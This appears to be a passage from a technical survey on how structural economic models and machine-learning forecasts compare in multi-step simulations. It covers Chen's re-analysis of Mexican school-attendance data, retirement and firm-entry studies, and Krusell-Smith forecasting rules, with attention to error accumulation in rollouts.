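CART builds a decision tree, which splits the children into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a child is older than 12, and predicts for each child the most common outcome in its group. C4.5 builds a similar tree but chooses its questions by a rule that doesn't favour variables with many values. A random forest grows many trees, each from a random resample of the data, and takes the majority vote. AdaBoost also combines many trees, but builds them in sequence, each time giving more weight to the children whose outcomes the earlier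 trees predicted wrongly. LASSO is a regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero.

Each of the five models predicts attendance from 43 variables, including the parents' income, the distance to a secondary school, the siblings' ages and the number of years a child is behind in school. None of them represents a family's preferences, budget or planning for the future.

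Chen took the training data from the same three unsubsidized groups that Todd and Wolpin had used, and dropped the records that lacked the family's income or a child's age, which left 12,595 of 14,039. The test data were the 4,626 records from the treated villages in 1998 that remained after the same cut. Chen kept the children whose families broke Todd and Wolpin's rules about which sibling may attend school or work, so the two studies cover slightly different sets of children.

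### One year ahead

For the treated families in 1998, the structural model's mean absolute error over eight groups of children was 2.76 percentage points. All five algorithms did better, with errors between 2.15 and 2.54. But the result looks different if the six larger groups are separated from the two smallest, the boys and girls aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school and were behind for their age:

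| Model | All eight groups | Six larger groups | Two smallest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 2.15 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Random forest | 2.18 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| LASSO | 2.31 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| CART | 2.53 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| C4.5 | 2.54 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Structural model | 2.76 | 1.1 | 7.8 |

In the six larger groups, the structural model was about twice as accurate as the best algorithm. Its overall score is worse because of the two smallest groups, where much depends on chance, so the algorithms' lead in this test is weak evidence.

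The test is also weak evidence of whether an algorithm can forecast the effect of a subsidy. Chen notes that the CART tree does not use family income, so it predicts the same attendance with or without the subsidy, and that the C4.5 tree does not capture the subsidy's effect either. LASSO includes the parents' income, but an extra 2,000 pesos changes the score behind its prediction by only 0.0025, while one more year behind in school changes it by 1.9. So three of the five algorithms predicted almost no effect, yet all three beat the structural model on the average over eight groups.

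They could do so because the test is scored on the level of attendance, which the subsidy changed only modestly. In Chen's sample, 77.0% of boys aged 12 to 15 attended school in the treated villages in 1998, against 76.9% in the control villages. For girls the figures were 76.2% and 67.3%. The economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data break down when a policy changes people's incentives. Chen concludes that this argument, known as the Lucas critique, may matter little for subsidies of this kind, but the test is not strong evidence against it, because a forecaster can pass by predicting no change in behaviour.

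A more recent benchmark, *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), handles this problem by including a baseline that assumes households don't respond to policies or shocks. It has 32 prediction tasks from six surveys of American households, such as predicting spending after a stimulus payment or earnings after a job loss. On the tasks about policies and shocks, the best language model's numeric error was 13.6% lower than this baseline's. Over all the numeric tasks, gradient-boosted trees, which like AdaBoost build their trees in sequence, reduced the error by 19%, and the best language model reduced it by 12.2%.

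These scores measure predictions from each household's recorded history, not rollouts. Huang and colleagues found one bias that would probably matter in a rollout. When the models predicted people's stated probabilities, for instance of inflation, they changed the answers too readily; about 27% of the real answers exactly repeated the previous ones. A model that underestimates persistence loses the effect of past events too fast, as the forecaster's lake did.

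### Four models in a loop

For the one-year test, Chen needed only a model of attendance, because the survey supplied everything else. A simulation that starts at the wedding has to produce the rest of the family's state itself, which took three more models, known as auxiliary models. Each simulated year runs as follows:

1. A random forest predicts the parents' income from the father's age, the spouses' ages at the wedding, their education and the distances to the nearest city and secondary school.
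2. A logistic regression takes this income, the parents' ages and the children born so far, and predicts whether the woman becomes pregnant.
3. One of the five algorithms predicts for each child whether it attends school.
4. Another random forest predicts whether each pupil fails the year.
5. The program updates the family, and the next year starts from the result.

Errors can enter at any of the first four steps and feed back through the fifth. Suppose the simulation wrongly makes a boy fail a grade. He is then a year behind, and the attendance algorithms rely heavily on the number of years behind. In Todd and Wolpin's data, 88% of boys aged 13 to 15 who were not behind attended school, compared with 80% of those one year behind, 66% of those two years behind and 49% of those further behind. A boy who drops out in the simulation also falls further behind, which makes him less likely to return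 the next year.

Chen chose the auxiliary models by how well they fitted the training data, which worked poorly for school failure. The random forest had the lowest error on the training data, 3.3 points, but its error on the treated families of 1998 was 9.4 points, compared with 3.4 for a logistic regression. Only about 10% of pupils fail a year, so 9.4 points is almost as large as the failure rate. Because of distribution shift, the error on unfamiliar families matters more for a rollout.

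### Why predicted incomes vary too little

Income has the fewest predictors of the three auxiliary quantities, because little about a couple's later earnings is known at the wedding. Two couples with the same ages, education and location get the same predicted income, even if their actual incomes differ.

Predicted incomes vary less than real ones because they include only the part of the variance that the predictors explain. Parents' incomes in Todd and Wolpin's sample average about 11,800 pesos a year, with a standard deviation of about 12,600. If the predictors explained 10% of the variance, the predicted incomes would have a standard deviation of √0.10 × 12,600, or about 4,000 pesos. The real share is probably smaller, since the LASSO version of the income model had a typical error of about 12,500 pesos on its own training data, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the incomes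 themselves.

If school attendance depended linearly on income, the errors from simulated incomes that vary too little would cancel in the average. But suppose families take a teenager out of school when they earn less than 6,000 pesos. One family earns 4,000 and another 20,000, and the model predicts 12,000 for both. Both teenagers then stay in school in the simulation, while in reality one leaves.

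*Modelling multiple disease risk factors for microsimulation studies* (Church and Jackson, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in health simulations. It reviews methods for generating artificial people, year by year, with realistic blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. A doctor predicting one patient's blood pressure should use the expected value. A simulation of a population should draw each value at random around that expectation, because real people differ. These random draws make individual predictions less accurate. If the unexplained part of income has a standard deviation of 12,000 pesos, the expected value has a typical error of 12,000 pesos, and a realistic random draw has one of √2 × 12,000, or about 17,000. Choosing the model with the lowest individual error, as Chen did, therefore favours predictions that are too uniform for a simulation.

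Each family's draws also have to be realistically correlated from year to year. If a simulator drew an independent income for each family every year, incomes averaged over twenty years would differ by only 12,000/√20, or about 2,700 pesos, and almost no families would be poor over the long run. The structural model includes both a random shock each year and permanent differences between family types.

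However, the structural model's income predictions had a larger average error on the training data, 7,121 pesos against 4,721 for Chen's random forest. Chen points out that the forest's errors are several times the size of the subsidy and suggests that this spoiled the simulation. But the structural model drifted less than most of the algorithms despite its larger income errors, so error size can't be the whole reason. The missing variation is a more plausible explanation, although Chen did not test it.

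### Why pregnancies go missing

Of the 3,780 household records in Chen's training data, 489 (12.9%) include a pregnancy. A model that always predicts "no pregnancy" is therefore right 87.1% of the time. In a rollout, though, its couples would never have children, so there would be no school attendance to simulate.

A simulator could instead give every woman a 12.9% chance and draw at random. It would get the number of births right on average, but its prediction for an individual woman would be correct only 77% of the time (0.129² + 0.871²). A model can therefore have higher accuracy, the share of correct predictions, if it leaves out events that happen to a minority. Chen tried the standard remedies for such imbalanced data, which are to drop some of the records without a pregnancy, repeat those with one, or create artificial cases that lie between real ones. None fully solved the problem.

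The logistic regression that Chen finally used predicted too few pregnancies in nine of twelve groups of women, even when it started from observed data. The gap was largest at ages 25 to 29, when on average about 16% of women became pregnant and the model predicted 11%. If these yearly shortfalls continued from age 20 to 34, simulated women would have about 0.4 fewer children each than real women. The structural model instead produces too many births in a woman's twenties.

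The same mechanism may have distorted school attendance. Chen's description of the loop mentions only one random draw, for the sex of a new baby. If the other steps used the most likely outcome, a group with 70% attendance would be simulated with 100% attendance. This could explain why the random forest, AdaBoost and CART simulated attendance rates of 83% to 87% among girls aged 12 to 15, when the actual rates were 67% to 71%.

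### The long simulation, recalculated

CART made the largest error. In the control villages in 1997, 60.9% of boys aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school and were behind for their age attended school, but the CART simulation gave 22.2%, 38.7 points too low. For girls in the corresponding group, the simulated rate was 23.5 points too high. An overall average can hide such errors, as CART was only 4.2 points off across all boys aged 12 to 15 in those villages.

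Chen compares these results with the structural model's in three tables, one for each unsubsidized group of families. The table for the control villages in 1997 correctly reports the structural model's simulation from marriage. The other two instead report its one-year-ahead predictions, with the same figures as Chen's earlier tables of one-year results. The correct long-run figures are in Todd and Wolpin's working paper. Its column for the control villages in 1997 matches Chen's to the decimal, so the other two columns should be comparable as well.

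The mistake makes the structural model look better than it was. With the figures as printed, its mean error over the 24 group averages is 3.1 points. With the long-run figures it is 5.8. The last two columns of the next table are recalculated from the printed group averages, with this correction:

| Model | Mean error one year ahead, subsidized families | Mean error one year ahead, training families | Mean error from marriage | Largest error from marriage |
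|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2.54 | 0.86 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Structural model | 2.76 | 2.03 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| LASSO | 2.31 | 3.90 | 8.1 | 29.9 |
| AdaBoost | 2.15 | 3.72 | 8.8 | 25.6 |
| Random forest | 2.18 | 1.06 | 9.1 | 32.9 |
| CART | 2.53 | 4.58 | 12.3 | 38.7 |

The structural model still clearly beats four of the five algorithms, and its largest error is half that of the next best model. But it no longer beats C4.5 on average, contrary to Chen's conclusion that it outperformed all five.

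Whether C4.5 or the structural model is more accurate depends on the groups compared and the error measure. The 24 groups overlap, because children who are behind in school also belong to the group of all children aged 12 to 15, and those behind who have finished primary school are counted a third time. In the 12 broad groups, which do not overlap, C4.5 has a mean error of 2.9 points and the structural model 5.1. In the 12 narrower groups, the mean error is 7.4 for C4.5 and 6.4 for the structural model. Over all 24 groups, the structural model also has a lower root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, at 6.4 against 7.1. Its error also grew slightly less between the one-year predictions and the long simulation, by 3.7 points against 4.3 for C4.5.

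Differences between the samples matter about as much as the gap between the two models. Most of the actual attendance rates differ by less than 5 points. But among girls aged 12 to 15 in the treated villages in 1997, 62.9% attended school in Todd and Wolpin's sample and 71.3% in Chen's. Among those who had finished primary school but were behind, the rates were 30.3% and 41.1%. Scoring the structural model's simulations against Chen's attendance rates raises its mean error from 5.8 to 6.9. This is unfair to a model estimated on the other sample, but it shows that a lead of half a point means little. A fair comparison would re-estimate the structural model on Chen's records, which nobody appears to have done.

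### Whether the constraints deserve the credit

Chen writes in the introduction that a structural model can overcome a shortage of data by imposing choice constraints. In the results section, Chen writes more cautiously that the model "might be able to overcome this problem", and adds that its assumptions about unobserved differences between people might also help.

C4.5 does not fit well with the stronger version. It does not model a budget or preferences, and on the subsidized families it had the highest mean error, the highest root mean squared error and the lowest share of correct individual predictions of the five algorithms (80%, against 87% for the random forest). Yet it had the smallest mean error after the long simulation. Across the five algorithms, the rank correlation between results on the one-year test and in the long simulation is −0.3. Five models are too few to show a real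 negative relationship, but accuracy on the one-year test did not help in choosing among them.

C4.5 may have done well because the long simulation used the families it was trained on. Chen's C4.5 tree reproduced 98% of the individual attendance decisions in the training data, against 80% for the subsidized families, so it had largely memorized the training data. Memorized details could help a simulation that stays close to the real histories. But the random forest reproduced 99% of the training decisions and still drifted far more. Neither C4.5's result nor the structural model's shows how far either would drift for new families. Chen could have tested this by setting aside a random fifth of the families before fitting and simulating only those families, starting from marriage.

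All five algorithms used the same auxiliary models to predict income, pregnancy and school failure, so those models alone cannot explain why the mean error ended at 5.2 points for one algorithm and 12.3 for another. They may have made all five simulations worse, and some attendance algorithms may be more sensitive to their mistakes than others. But Chen's emphasis on income does not fit CART, the worst performer. Its tree does not use income, so income errors could affect it only indirectly, through the predicted births and school failures.

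Comparing the whole structural model with a whole learned simulation cannot isolate the effect of the constraints either, because the two also differ in how they treat pregnancies, the parents' foresight and lasting differences between families. The learned simulation also has constraints, since children in it move through the grades year by year and the CART tree learned from the data that no child under six goes to school.

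Chen's claim that choice constraints explain the structural model's smaller drift is therefore a hypothesis. To test it, an economist would have to change one feature at a time and repeat the long simulation, for example by removing the family types from the structural model or by adding lasting random differences in income to the learned one. If the learned model with those differences drifted no more than the structural model, the explanation would be variation between families rather than choice constraints.

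*Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (Dumont, Alsaloum and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with MikroSim, a simulation of the whole German population in which 14 modules for births, deaths, education, work and so on update each person in turn. Only the employment module varied, in every combination of its design choices, while the other modules stayed fixed. This took 518,000 runs of about 80 minutes each, even though the runs covered only the 36 districts of one federal state.

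One choice was how many variables the employment model used. The simplest version used only a person's sex, age and previous employment, and explained about 58% of the deviance, which measures how well the model fits yearly changes. The most detailed version explained about 62%. Despite this small difference in one-step fit, the number of variables accounted for almost half of the variance between simulations in 2040 for the typical indicator, and 89% for the most affected one. When Dumont and colleagues left out the simplest version, the number of variables hardly mattered.

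The choice between a random forest and a logistic regression had a much smaller effect. The forest was slightly more accurate one step ahead, and for the typical indicator the choice accounted for 2% of the variance in 2040, or 5% when the simplest version was left out. In Chen's simulations, the choice of algorithm more than doubled the error. One likely reason for the difference is that MikroSim draws each change at random from the predicted probabilities, as Church and Jackson recommend, so a model with accurate probabilities also produces roughly the right number of people who change jobs or stop working. The German models also had far more data, from a compulsory survey of 0.7% of households.

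For the years up to 2022, MikroSim constrains its simulations by adjusting the predicted probabilities so that the totals match official statistics, such as the number of unemployed people in each district. Over those years, the simulations differed little in total employment but considerably in the share of mothers with jobs, which the adjustment does not constrain. From 2023 the simulations ran without new totals, and the variance between them rose strongly for most indicators. Because nobody yet knows the true figures for 2040, the study measures disagreement between simulations and can't show which version drifts least. It does show that simulations constrained to the same total can still diverge on the groups within it.

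## Structural forecasts of careers, retirement and firm entry

Economists have also compared structural and statistical forecasts of young men's careers, retirement from an American company, and simulated firms' entry into a market. Most of these forecasts look one period ahead from observed data, but under conditions that differ from those in the fitting data. They test whether a model still works when incentives change, which is the strength economists usually claim for structural models.

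The claim rests on the Lucas critique. At the American company, 26% of the 60-year-olds left in 1980, when workers with thirty years of service could draw a full pension from that age. A statistical model fitted to that year would still predict many departures at 60 if the company moved the full pension to 62. A structural model estimates how much workers value money and free time, then uses those estimates to predict what they would do under the new rules. Its forecast can remain accurate if those preferences stay the same.

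The model's assumptions also have to be right, and Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, point out that nothing guarantees this. They quote James Heckman, who in 2000 called the record of structural estimation "at best, mixed", and John Rust, who in 2014 asked whether structural estimation had made policy forecasts more accurate in the decades since Lucas's paper.

### Careers after the age of 26

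In *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Wolpin and Keane (1995) estimated a structural model of schooling, work and occupation from 11 years of data on young American men. For the version published in 1997, they fitted the model to ages 16 to 26, forecast occupations at ages 27 to 44, and checked the forecasts against a government survey for 1989 to 1995. To reach age 44, the model has to simulate 18 yearly choices beyond the last age in its data, so this forecast is closer to a rollout than any other in this section.

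Todd and Wolpin report that the structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. They don't say by how much. A version in which the men ignored the future gave forecasts of occupations and wages that Todd and Wolpin call "incredible". A likely reason is that much of an early career is investment. If the men ignore the future, the model can explain why they go to college only by assuming that they enjoy it, which is a poor basis for predicting what they will do at 40.

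Todd and Wolpin warn that this kind of test may not separate good models from mediocre ones. Occupations change with age in a regular way, so a model that has captured the trend up to 26 can get much of the rest right by continuing it. The comparison also mixes drift with differences between generations. A man aged 44 in 1995 was born in 1951, but one aged 16 in 1978 was born in 1962. If the forecast for age 44 doesn't match the older men, the model may have drifted, or the younger men may be heading for different careers.

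### An unexpected retirement bonus

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) ran a cleaner test in *Three Models of Retirement*. They fitted their models to the 1980 decisions of 993 male office workers aged 50 or over at one large company. In 1982 the company unexpectedly offered staff, mainly those aged 55 to 65, a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year, and departure rates roughly doubled. The economists used the 1980 estimates to predict how many of the 800 men still at the company would leave at each age.

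The simplest model was a probit, which converts a weighted sum of a worker's characteristics into a probability of leaving. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted ten versions with different characteristics, such as age, next year's wage and the value of the pension.

In the option value model, a worker compares retiring now with retiring at each later age up to 70, and keeps working if any later date is worth more. For one 50-year-old in the sample, leaving at once was worth about $28,000 in benefits, while staying until 60 was worth about $184,000 in wages and benefits. The model estimates from the data how heavily workers discount the future and how much more they value a dollar when they are not working.

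A dynamic programming model, like Todd and Wolpin's, also includes the value of being able to decide later. Suppose two future retirement dates will each turn out to be worth either 90 or 110, with equal probability and independently of each other. The option value model uses each date's expected value, which is 100. But a worker who can wait and pick the better date will get 110 three times out of four, so waiting has an expected value of 105.

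The next table gives a chi-square statistic for six of the models. It measures the gap between the predicted and actual numbers of retirements at each age, so lower values are better.

| Model | 1980, used for fitting | 1982, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with a preset option value | 59.1 | 180.3 |
| Probit with a preset option value and age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit with pension, Social Security and wages | 28.2 | 67.5 |
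| Option value model | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, extreme-value shocks | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The probit that fitted 1980 best did much worse in 1982 than the option value model, which had fitted 1980 poorly. Every probit did worse under the bonus than every version of the two forward-looking models. The ten probits scored 57 or more, while the eight forward-looking versions scored between 24 and 44.

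The probit that included age fitted the 1980 departures well but wrongly predicted almost no response to the bonus, because it captured the ages at which people left but little about their reasons. The probit with pension and wage variables greatly overpredicted the response. Lumsdaine and colleagues suggest that this is because its rule covers only one year ahead, while workers consider all their possible retirement dates. In their view, dynamic programming did not clearly improve on the simpler option value rule. They judge the option value model slightly better under the bonus, although dynamic programming does better on their own statistics.

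The forward-looking models also made errors. In 1980, 17 of the 20 men aged 65 (85%) left their jobs, but the option value model predicted that 35% would. Lumsdaine and colleagues think that people retire at 65 for reasons that are unrelated to pay or pensions and that their model cannot represent.

The 1982 predictions also show how yearly errors combine. The option value model overpredicted the departure rate at each age from 55 to 58 by 5 to 13 percentage points. Lumsdaine and colleagues applied the yearly rates in sequence to a hypothetical group of workers from age 50. At the predicted rates, 64% of them have left by 58, compared with 38% at the actual rates. By 62 the figures are 96% and 95%. The gap closes because the model's rates are too low after 60 and because workers who have left cannot leave again. A comparison at 62 alone would therefore miss the large errors at earlier ages.

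Structural models that fit equally well can predict different effects from a new policy. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated the removal of early Social Security benefits, which start at 62. The share of 62-year-olds retiring fell from 26% to 22% in the option value model, and from 27% to 18% in the dynamic programming model with extreme-value shocks. They then re-estimated the other dynamic programming model without the company pension, as economists who lacked pension data had often done. The predicted share retiring at 62 fell from 24% to 21% with the pension, but from 29% to 8% without it. Because the only benefits in the reduced model came from Social Security, its estimate of Social Security's effect included the pension's effects as well. Nobody could check these predictions, since the policy existed only in the simulation.

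### Firms that do not plan as the theory assumes

Mao and Zheng studied wrong theories directly, by simulating markets in which they knew the truth. In each market, 10,000 firms decide every period whether to operate. A firm outside the market weighs the cost of entry against the profits it expects. Profits rise over 500 periods. Few firms enter during most of the first 250, which Mao and Zheng used for fitting, and many more enter in the last 250.

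The structural model assumes that firms foresee future profits correctly. That assumption is true in one experiment. In another, firms expect today's profits to last forever, and in a third they care only about the current period. The competing statistical model predicts the number of firms from current profits and the number of firms in recent periods.

They also tested a hybrid, which pulls a flexible statistical model towards the theory. The economist first fits the structural model to half of the data and uses it to simulate artificial data, which can include conditions that have not yet occurred. Fitting the flexible model g to the artificial data gives the coefficients that the theory implies, θ_M. The economist then fits g to the other half of the real data by choosing the coefficients θ that minimize

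Σ (y − g(x; θ))² + λ‖θ − θ_M‖²

The first term is the usual squared error, and the second is a penalty for straying from the theory. With λ = 0 the data decide everything, and with a very large λ the theory does. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the result is a weighted average:

θ = (data estimate + λ × theory's value) / (1 + λ)

If the data give a coefficient of 2, the theory gives 1 and λ is 3, the hybrid uses 1.25. Mao and Zheng choose λ by testing how well each value predicts data left out of the fit.

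The table shows averages over 100 simulations. The outcome is the share of firms in the market, so a bias of 0.16 is 16 percentage points.

| How firms really behave | Model | Mean squared error, periods 1–250 | Bias, periods 251–500 | Mean squared error, periods 251–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee profits | Statistical | 0.0033 | 0.135 | 0.040 |
| | Structural | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| | Hybrid | 0.0009 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
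| Expect no change | Statistical | 0.0085 | 0.126 | 0.737 |
| | Structural | 0.0023 | 0.162 | 0.073 |
| | Hybrid | 0.0004 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Ignore the future | Statistical | 0.0031 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| | Structural | 0.0026 | 0.211 | 0.099 |
| | Hybrid | 0.0004 | 0.074 | 0.109 |

The structural model was easily the best when its theory was right. With the wrong theory, it still predicted the rise in entry, which the statistical model missed, but its bias was larger than the statistical model's. It put too many firms in the market, and its predicted booms began too early and ended too late. The wrong structural models had errors of only 0.002 to 0.003 in the fitting periods, so it would have been hard to tell from the data available at the time that they were wrong.

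Mao and Zheng conclude that the hybrid is clearly superior to a wrong structural model in both experiments. Their figures support this for bias, but when firms ignored the future, the hybrid had the largest mean squared error of the three. The same happened in their simulated auctions, where they fitted models to auctions with 5 to 30 bidders and predicted winning bids with up to 50. Across the two studies, a wrong theory had to extrapolate in four tests. The hybrid had the smallest bias in all four, but the smallest mean squared error in only two and the largest in the other two. Its predictions were right on average but varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next, so an economist with only one dataset could get a prediction that is far off.

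Mao and Zheng made one-step predictions for these 250 later periods, not a 250-step rollout. They also gave the structural model the future path of profits, which a real forecaster would not have.

A rollout would probably separate the models further. Suppose 95% of the firms in a market stay each period and 10% of those outside enter. If n is the share of firms in the market, then

n(t+1) = 0.95 n(t) + 0.10 (1 − n(t))

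and n settles at 66.7%. A structural model that puts the entry rate at 12% is off by only 0.7 points in a one-step prediction from there. In a rollout its share settles at 70.6%, an error of 3.9 points, nearly six times as large. But the error stops growing. As with school attendance in Mexico, the amplification factor is the difference between two probabilities (here 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83), which cannot exceed 1. The share also stays between 0 and 100%. The statistical model and the hybrid have no such limits, and Mao and Zheng report that the hybrid overshot when nearly every firm was in the market. In a rollout, that overshoot would carry over into the next period.

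This supports using simple accounting limits, which a statistical model could adopt too. Mao and Zheng also argue for choice constraints. In a small example, they give consumers the wrong preferences but the right budget, and the hybrid still predicts demand at unfamiliar prices much better than a curve fitted to the data alone. They argue that the budget and the assumption that consumers choose the best option within it provide useful information even when the preferences are wrong.

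Approximating a correct theory can also make its forecasts worse. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) simulates an economy with a model based on the choices of households and firms. A common shortcut replaces such a model with a straight-line approximation around its normal state. Far from that state, the approximation had an error of 0.80, against 0.37 for a plain neural network. Training the network on data simulated by the full structural model under a wide range of conditions cut its error under a changed policy from 1.18 to 0.06, but did not reduce its error after extreme shocks. The gain depends on the theory being right, because the theory also supplied the test data.

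### Transfer and horizon

*Transfer* is a model's accuracy in a setting other than the one that supplied its data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of structural and statistical models on transfer. It used experiments in which people in 44 groups stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a lottery ticket, so it did not test forecasts over time. The economic models were expected utility, in which people weigh each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory, which also lets them distort the probabilities. The statistical models were a random forest and a kernel regression, which predicts from similar cases.

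When the training and test data came from the same group, the two algorithms narrowly beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the test group itself. In the worst 5% of cases, this ratio was above 2.62 for prospect theory and above 6.42 for the forest.

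The difference came from the lotteries rather than the people. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people had judged almost the same lotteries, and the economic models and the algorithms transferred about equally well across these groups. Andrews and colleagues illustrate why new lotteries are harder to predict. Suppose the only training example is a 50% chance of $10, which someone values at $3. Expected utility can match this with the right degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree can match it by always predicting $3. Now suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.80, while the tree still predicts $3. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, the gap between the economic models and the algorithms narrowed.

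The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses this result alongside a study in which structural models gave better recommendations for cash transfers in new places than algorithms did. It adds that economists need more evidence on how widely the pattern holds.

Neither finding shows that structural models drift less, because a model can transfer well to new settings and still drift. If the forecaster who put the lake's coefficient at 0.90 instead of 0.95 applied the model to other lakes that follow the same true rule, its one-step forecasts would be equally accurate at each of them, but its simulated floods would all recede too fast. A model can also drift very little in its own setting and fail in a new one. For example, a model that always predicts the normal level would fail at a lake with a different normal level.

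Transfer is relevant to distribution shift because the unfamiliar inputs in a rollout are much like the new lotteries, and the results of Andrews and colleagues suggest that a structural model would handle them better. The results are not evidence about amplification, because each prediction about a lottery is made separately and no error becomes an input to another prediction.

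## A forecasting rule with a near-perfect one-step fit

A structural model can contain a fitted one-step rule. The best-known example is Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's 1998 model of an economy with many unequal households. Like the Mexican families in Todd and Wolpin's model, these households keep to a budget and plan ahead, but they forecast the economy with a simple regression. The regression's one-quarter-ahead forecasts have an R-squared (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

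### Forecasting with an average

Households in the model can lose their jobs at random and cannot insure against this, so they save to protect themselves. Firms use the savings as capital, such as machines and buildings. The economy switches between good times, when productivity is high, and bad times, when it is low. In the usual settings, 4% of workers are unemployed in good times and 10% in bad times (Scheidegger, 2026, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a graduate lecture script).

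To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast wages and the return on savings. Both depend on the economy's total capital, because more capital raises wages and lowers the return. Next quarter's capital is the sum of what all households save this quarter, and how much each household saves depends on its wealth and whether it has a job. The state of this economy therefore includes the whole distribution of wealth, and no computer can work out a household's best choice for every possible distribution.

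Krusell and Smith replaced the distribution with one number, the average capital m, and a rule for forecasting it:

ln m(t+1) = A + B ln m(t)

The rule has one pair of coefficients for good times and another for bad. It works well if rich and poor households save nearly the same share of an extra dollar. If each saves 95 cents, moving a dollar from one household to another leaves total saving unchanged, so only the average matters. Households close to the borrowing limit save less of an extra dollar, but they own little of the capital. Economists call this result *approximate aggregation*.

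The households' choices depend on the rule, and the rule has to describe the outcome of those choices. The economist finds a rule that fits the behaviour it causes by going round a loop:

1. Guess A and B for good and bad times.
2. Assume that the rule is right, and calculate the best saving decision for every combination of wealth, job status, average capital and productivity.
3. Simulate, say, 10,000 households that follow these decisions for many quarters, and record their average capital.
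4. Regress each quarter's average on the previous quarter's, separately for good and bad times, to get new coefficients.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new coefficients until they stop changing and the R-squared is at least 0.9999.

The standard version takes about 20 rounds.

In step 2, households use the rule to look much further ahead than one quarter, because the value of having savings next quarter depends on wages and returns in the quarter after that, and so on. Their forecast of a distant quarter is an *iterated forecast*, made by applying a one-step model repeatedly. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, households still give the 100th quarter ahead 37% as much weight as the present one.

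### What the R-squared can hide

The regression in step 4 predicts each quarter's average capital from the previous quarter's simulated average, so its R-squared measures static accuracy. In the lecture slides *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents*, Den Haan (2010) identifies this as the main problem with using the R-squared to judge the rule.

The slides list other weaknesses of R-squared. Adding terms to the regression never lowers it on the same data. It is an average, so a few bad quarters hardly affect it. It also depends on whether the equation predicts the level of capital or its change. Capital changes slowly, and if its quarterly changes have 1% of the variance of its level, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" gets an R-squared of 0.99 for the level. A rule with an R-squared of 0.9999 for the level then has an R-squared of 0.99 for the change, although its forecasts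 are identical.

A rule that is exactly right except that B is too low by 0.01 still has an R-squared of 0.9999. Each quarter's prediction misses by 0.01 times the deviation of log capital from its normal level, so the variance of the misses is 0.01², or 0.0001, times the variance of log capital. If B is too low by 0.1, the R-squared is still 0.99.

Den Haan made such changes to the fitted rule of the Krusell-Smith economy, each time adjusting the constant so that the average error stayed at zero. The third column of this table is how much log capital would vary over time if it followed the altered rule, and the last column is calculated from the coefficients:

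| Coefficient on last quarter's capital | R-squared | Standard deviation of log capital | Share of a capital shortfall left after 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.964 (fitted) | 0.999997 | 0.0248 | 48% |
| 0.954 | 0.9999 | 0.0217 | 39% |
| 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.0174 | 25% |
| 0.864 | 0.99 | 0.0113 | 5% |

With an R-squared of 0.9999, the true standard deviation is 14% higher than the rule implies, and with an R-squared of 0.99, it is 119% higher. The published article, *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion* (2010), opens with these figures and concludes that the R-squared has "fatal flaws" as a test of accuracy.

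To see how the gap builds up, suppose that average capital really keeps 96.4% of its deviation from normal each quarter, while the fitted rule uses 95.4%. Productivity then improves for good, which adds 0.2% to capital every quarter, and the rule includes this addition correctly. The table gives capital as a percentage above its old level:

| Quarter | True capital | Rule run on its own predictions | Gap | Error of the rule when given the true previous value |
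|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 3.94 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 5.41 | 4.31 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

After 100 quarters the gap is about 20 times the one-step error. It then levels off at 1.2 points because the rule's amplification factor, 0.954, is below 1. The error bound d/(1 − L) is exact here because all the one-step errors have the same sign.

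The importance of a 1.1% gap in capital depends on what the rule is used for. With the usual production function, in which a 1% change in capital changes wages by 0.36%, households would expect wages to be 0.4% lower than they turn out to be. That error is small for a study of ordinary booms and recessions. But capital ends up about 5.4% above its old level and the rule puts it at 4.3%, so an economist who used the rule to estimate the long-run effect of the improvement on capital would underestimate it by about a fifth.

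### Running the rule on its own predictions

The slides propose a rollout as the remedy. The economist simulates the households and records their average capital, then uses the rule to generate a second series from the same starting point and productivity changes, without using later values from the first series. Den Haan reports the largest gap between the two and looks at when it occurs. The slides also recommend plotting both series together and comparing their responses to a single shock.

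Because both series share the same productivity changes, the gap between them comes only from drift, not from unpredictable shocks. In the lake example, by contrast, giving a forecaster the recorded rainfall would make the forecast look more accurate than any real one could be. The households in the model already know how likely productivity is to change, so the test only has to check the rule for capital.

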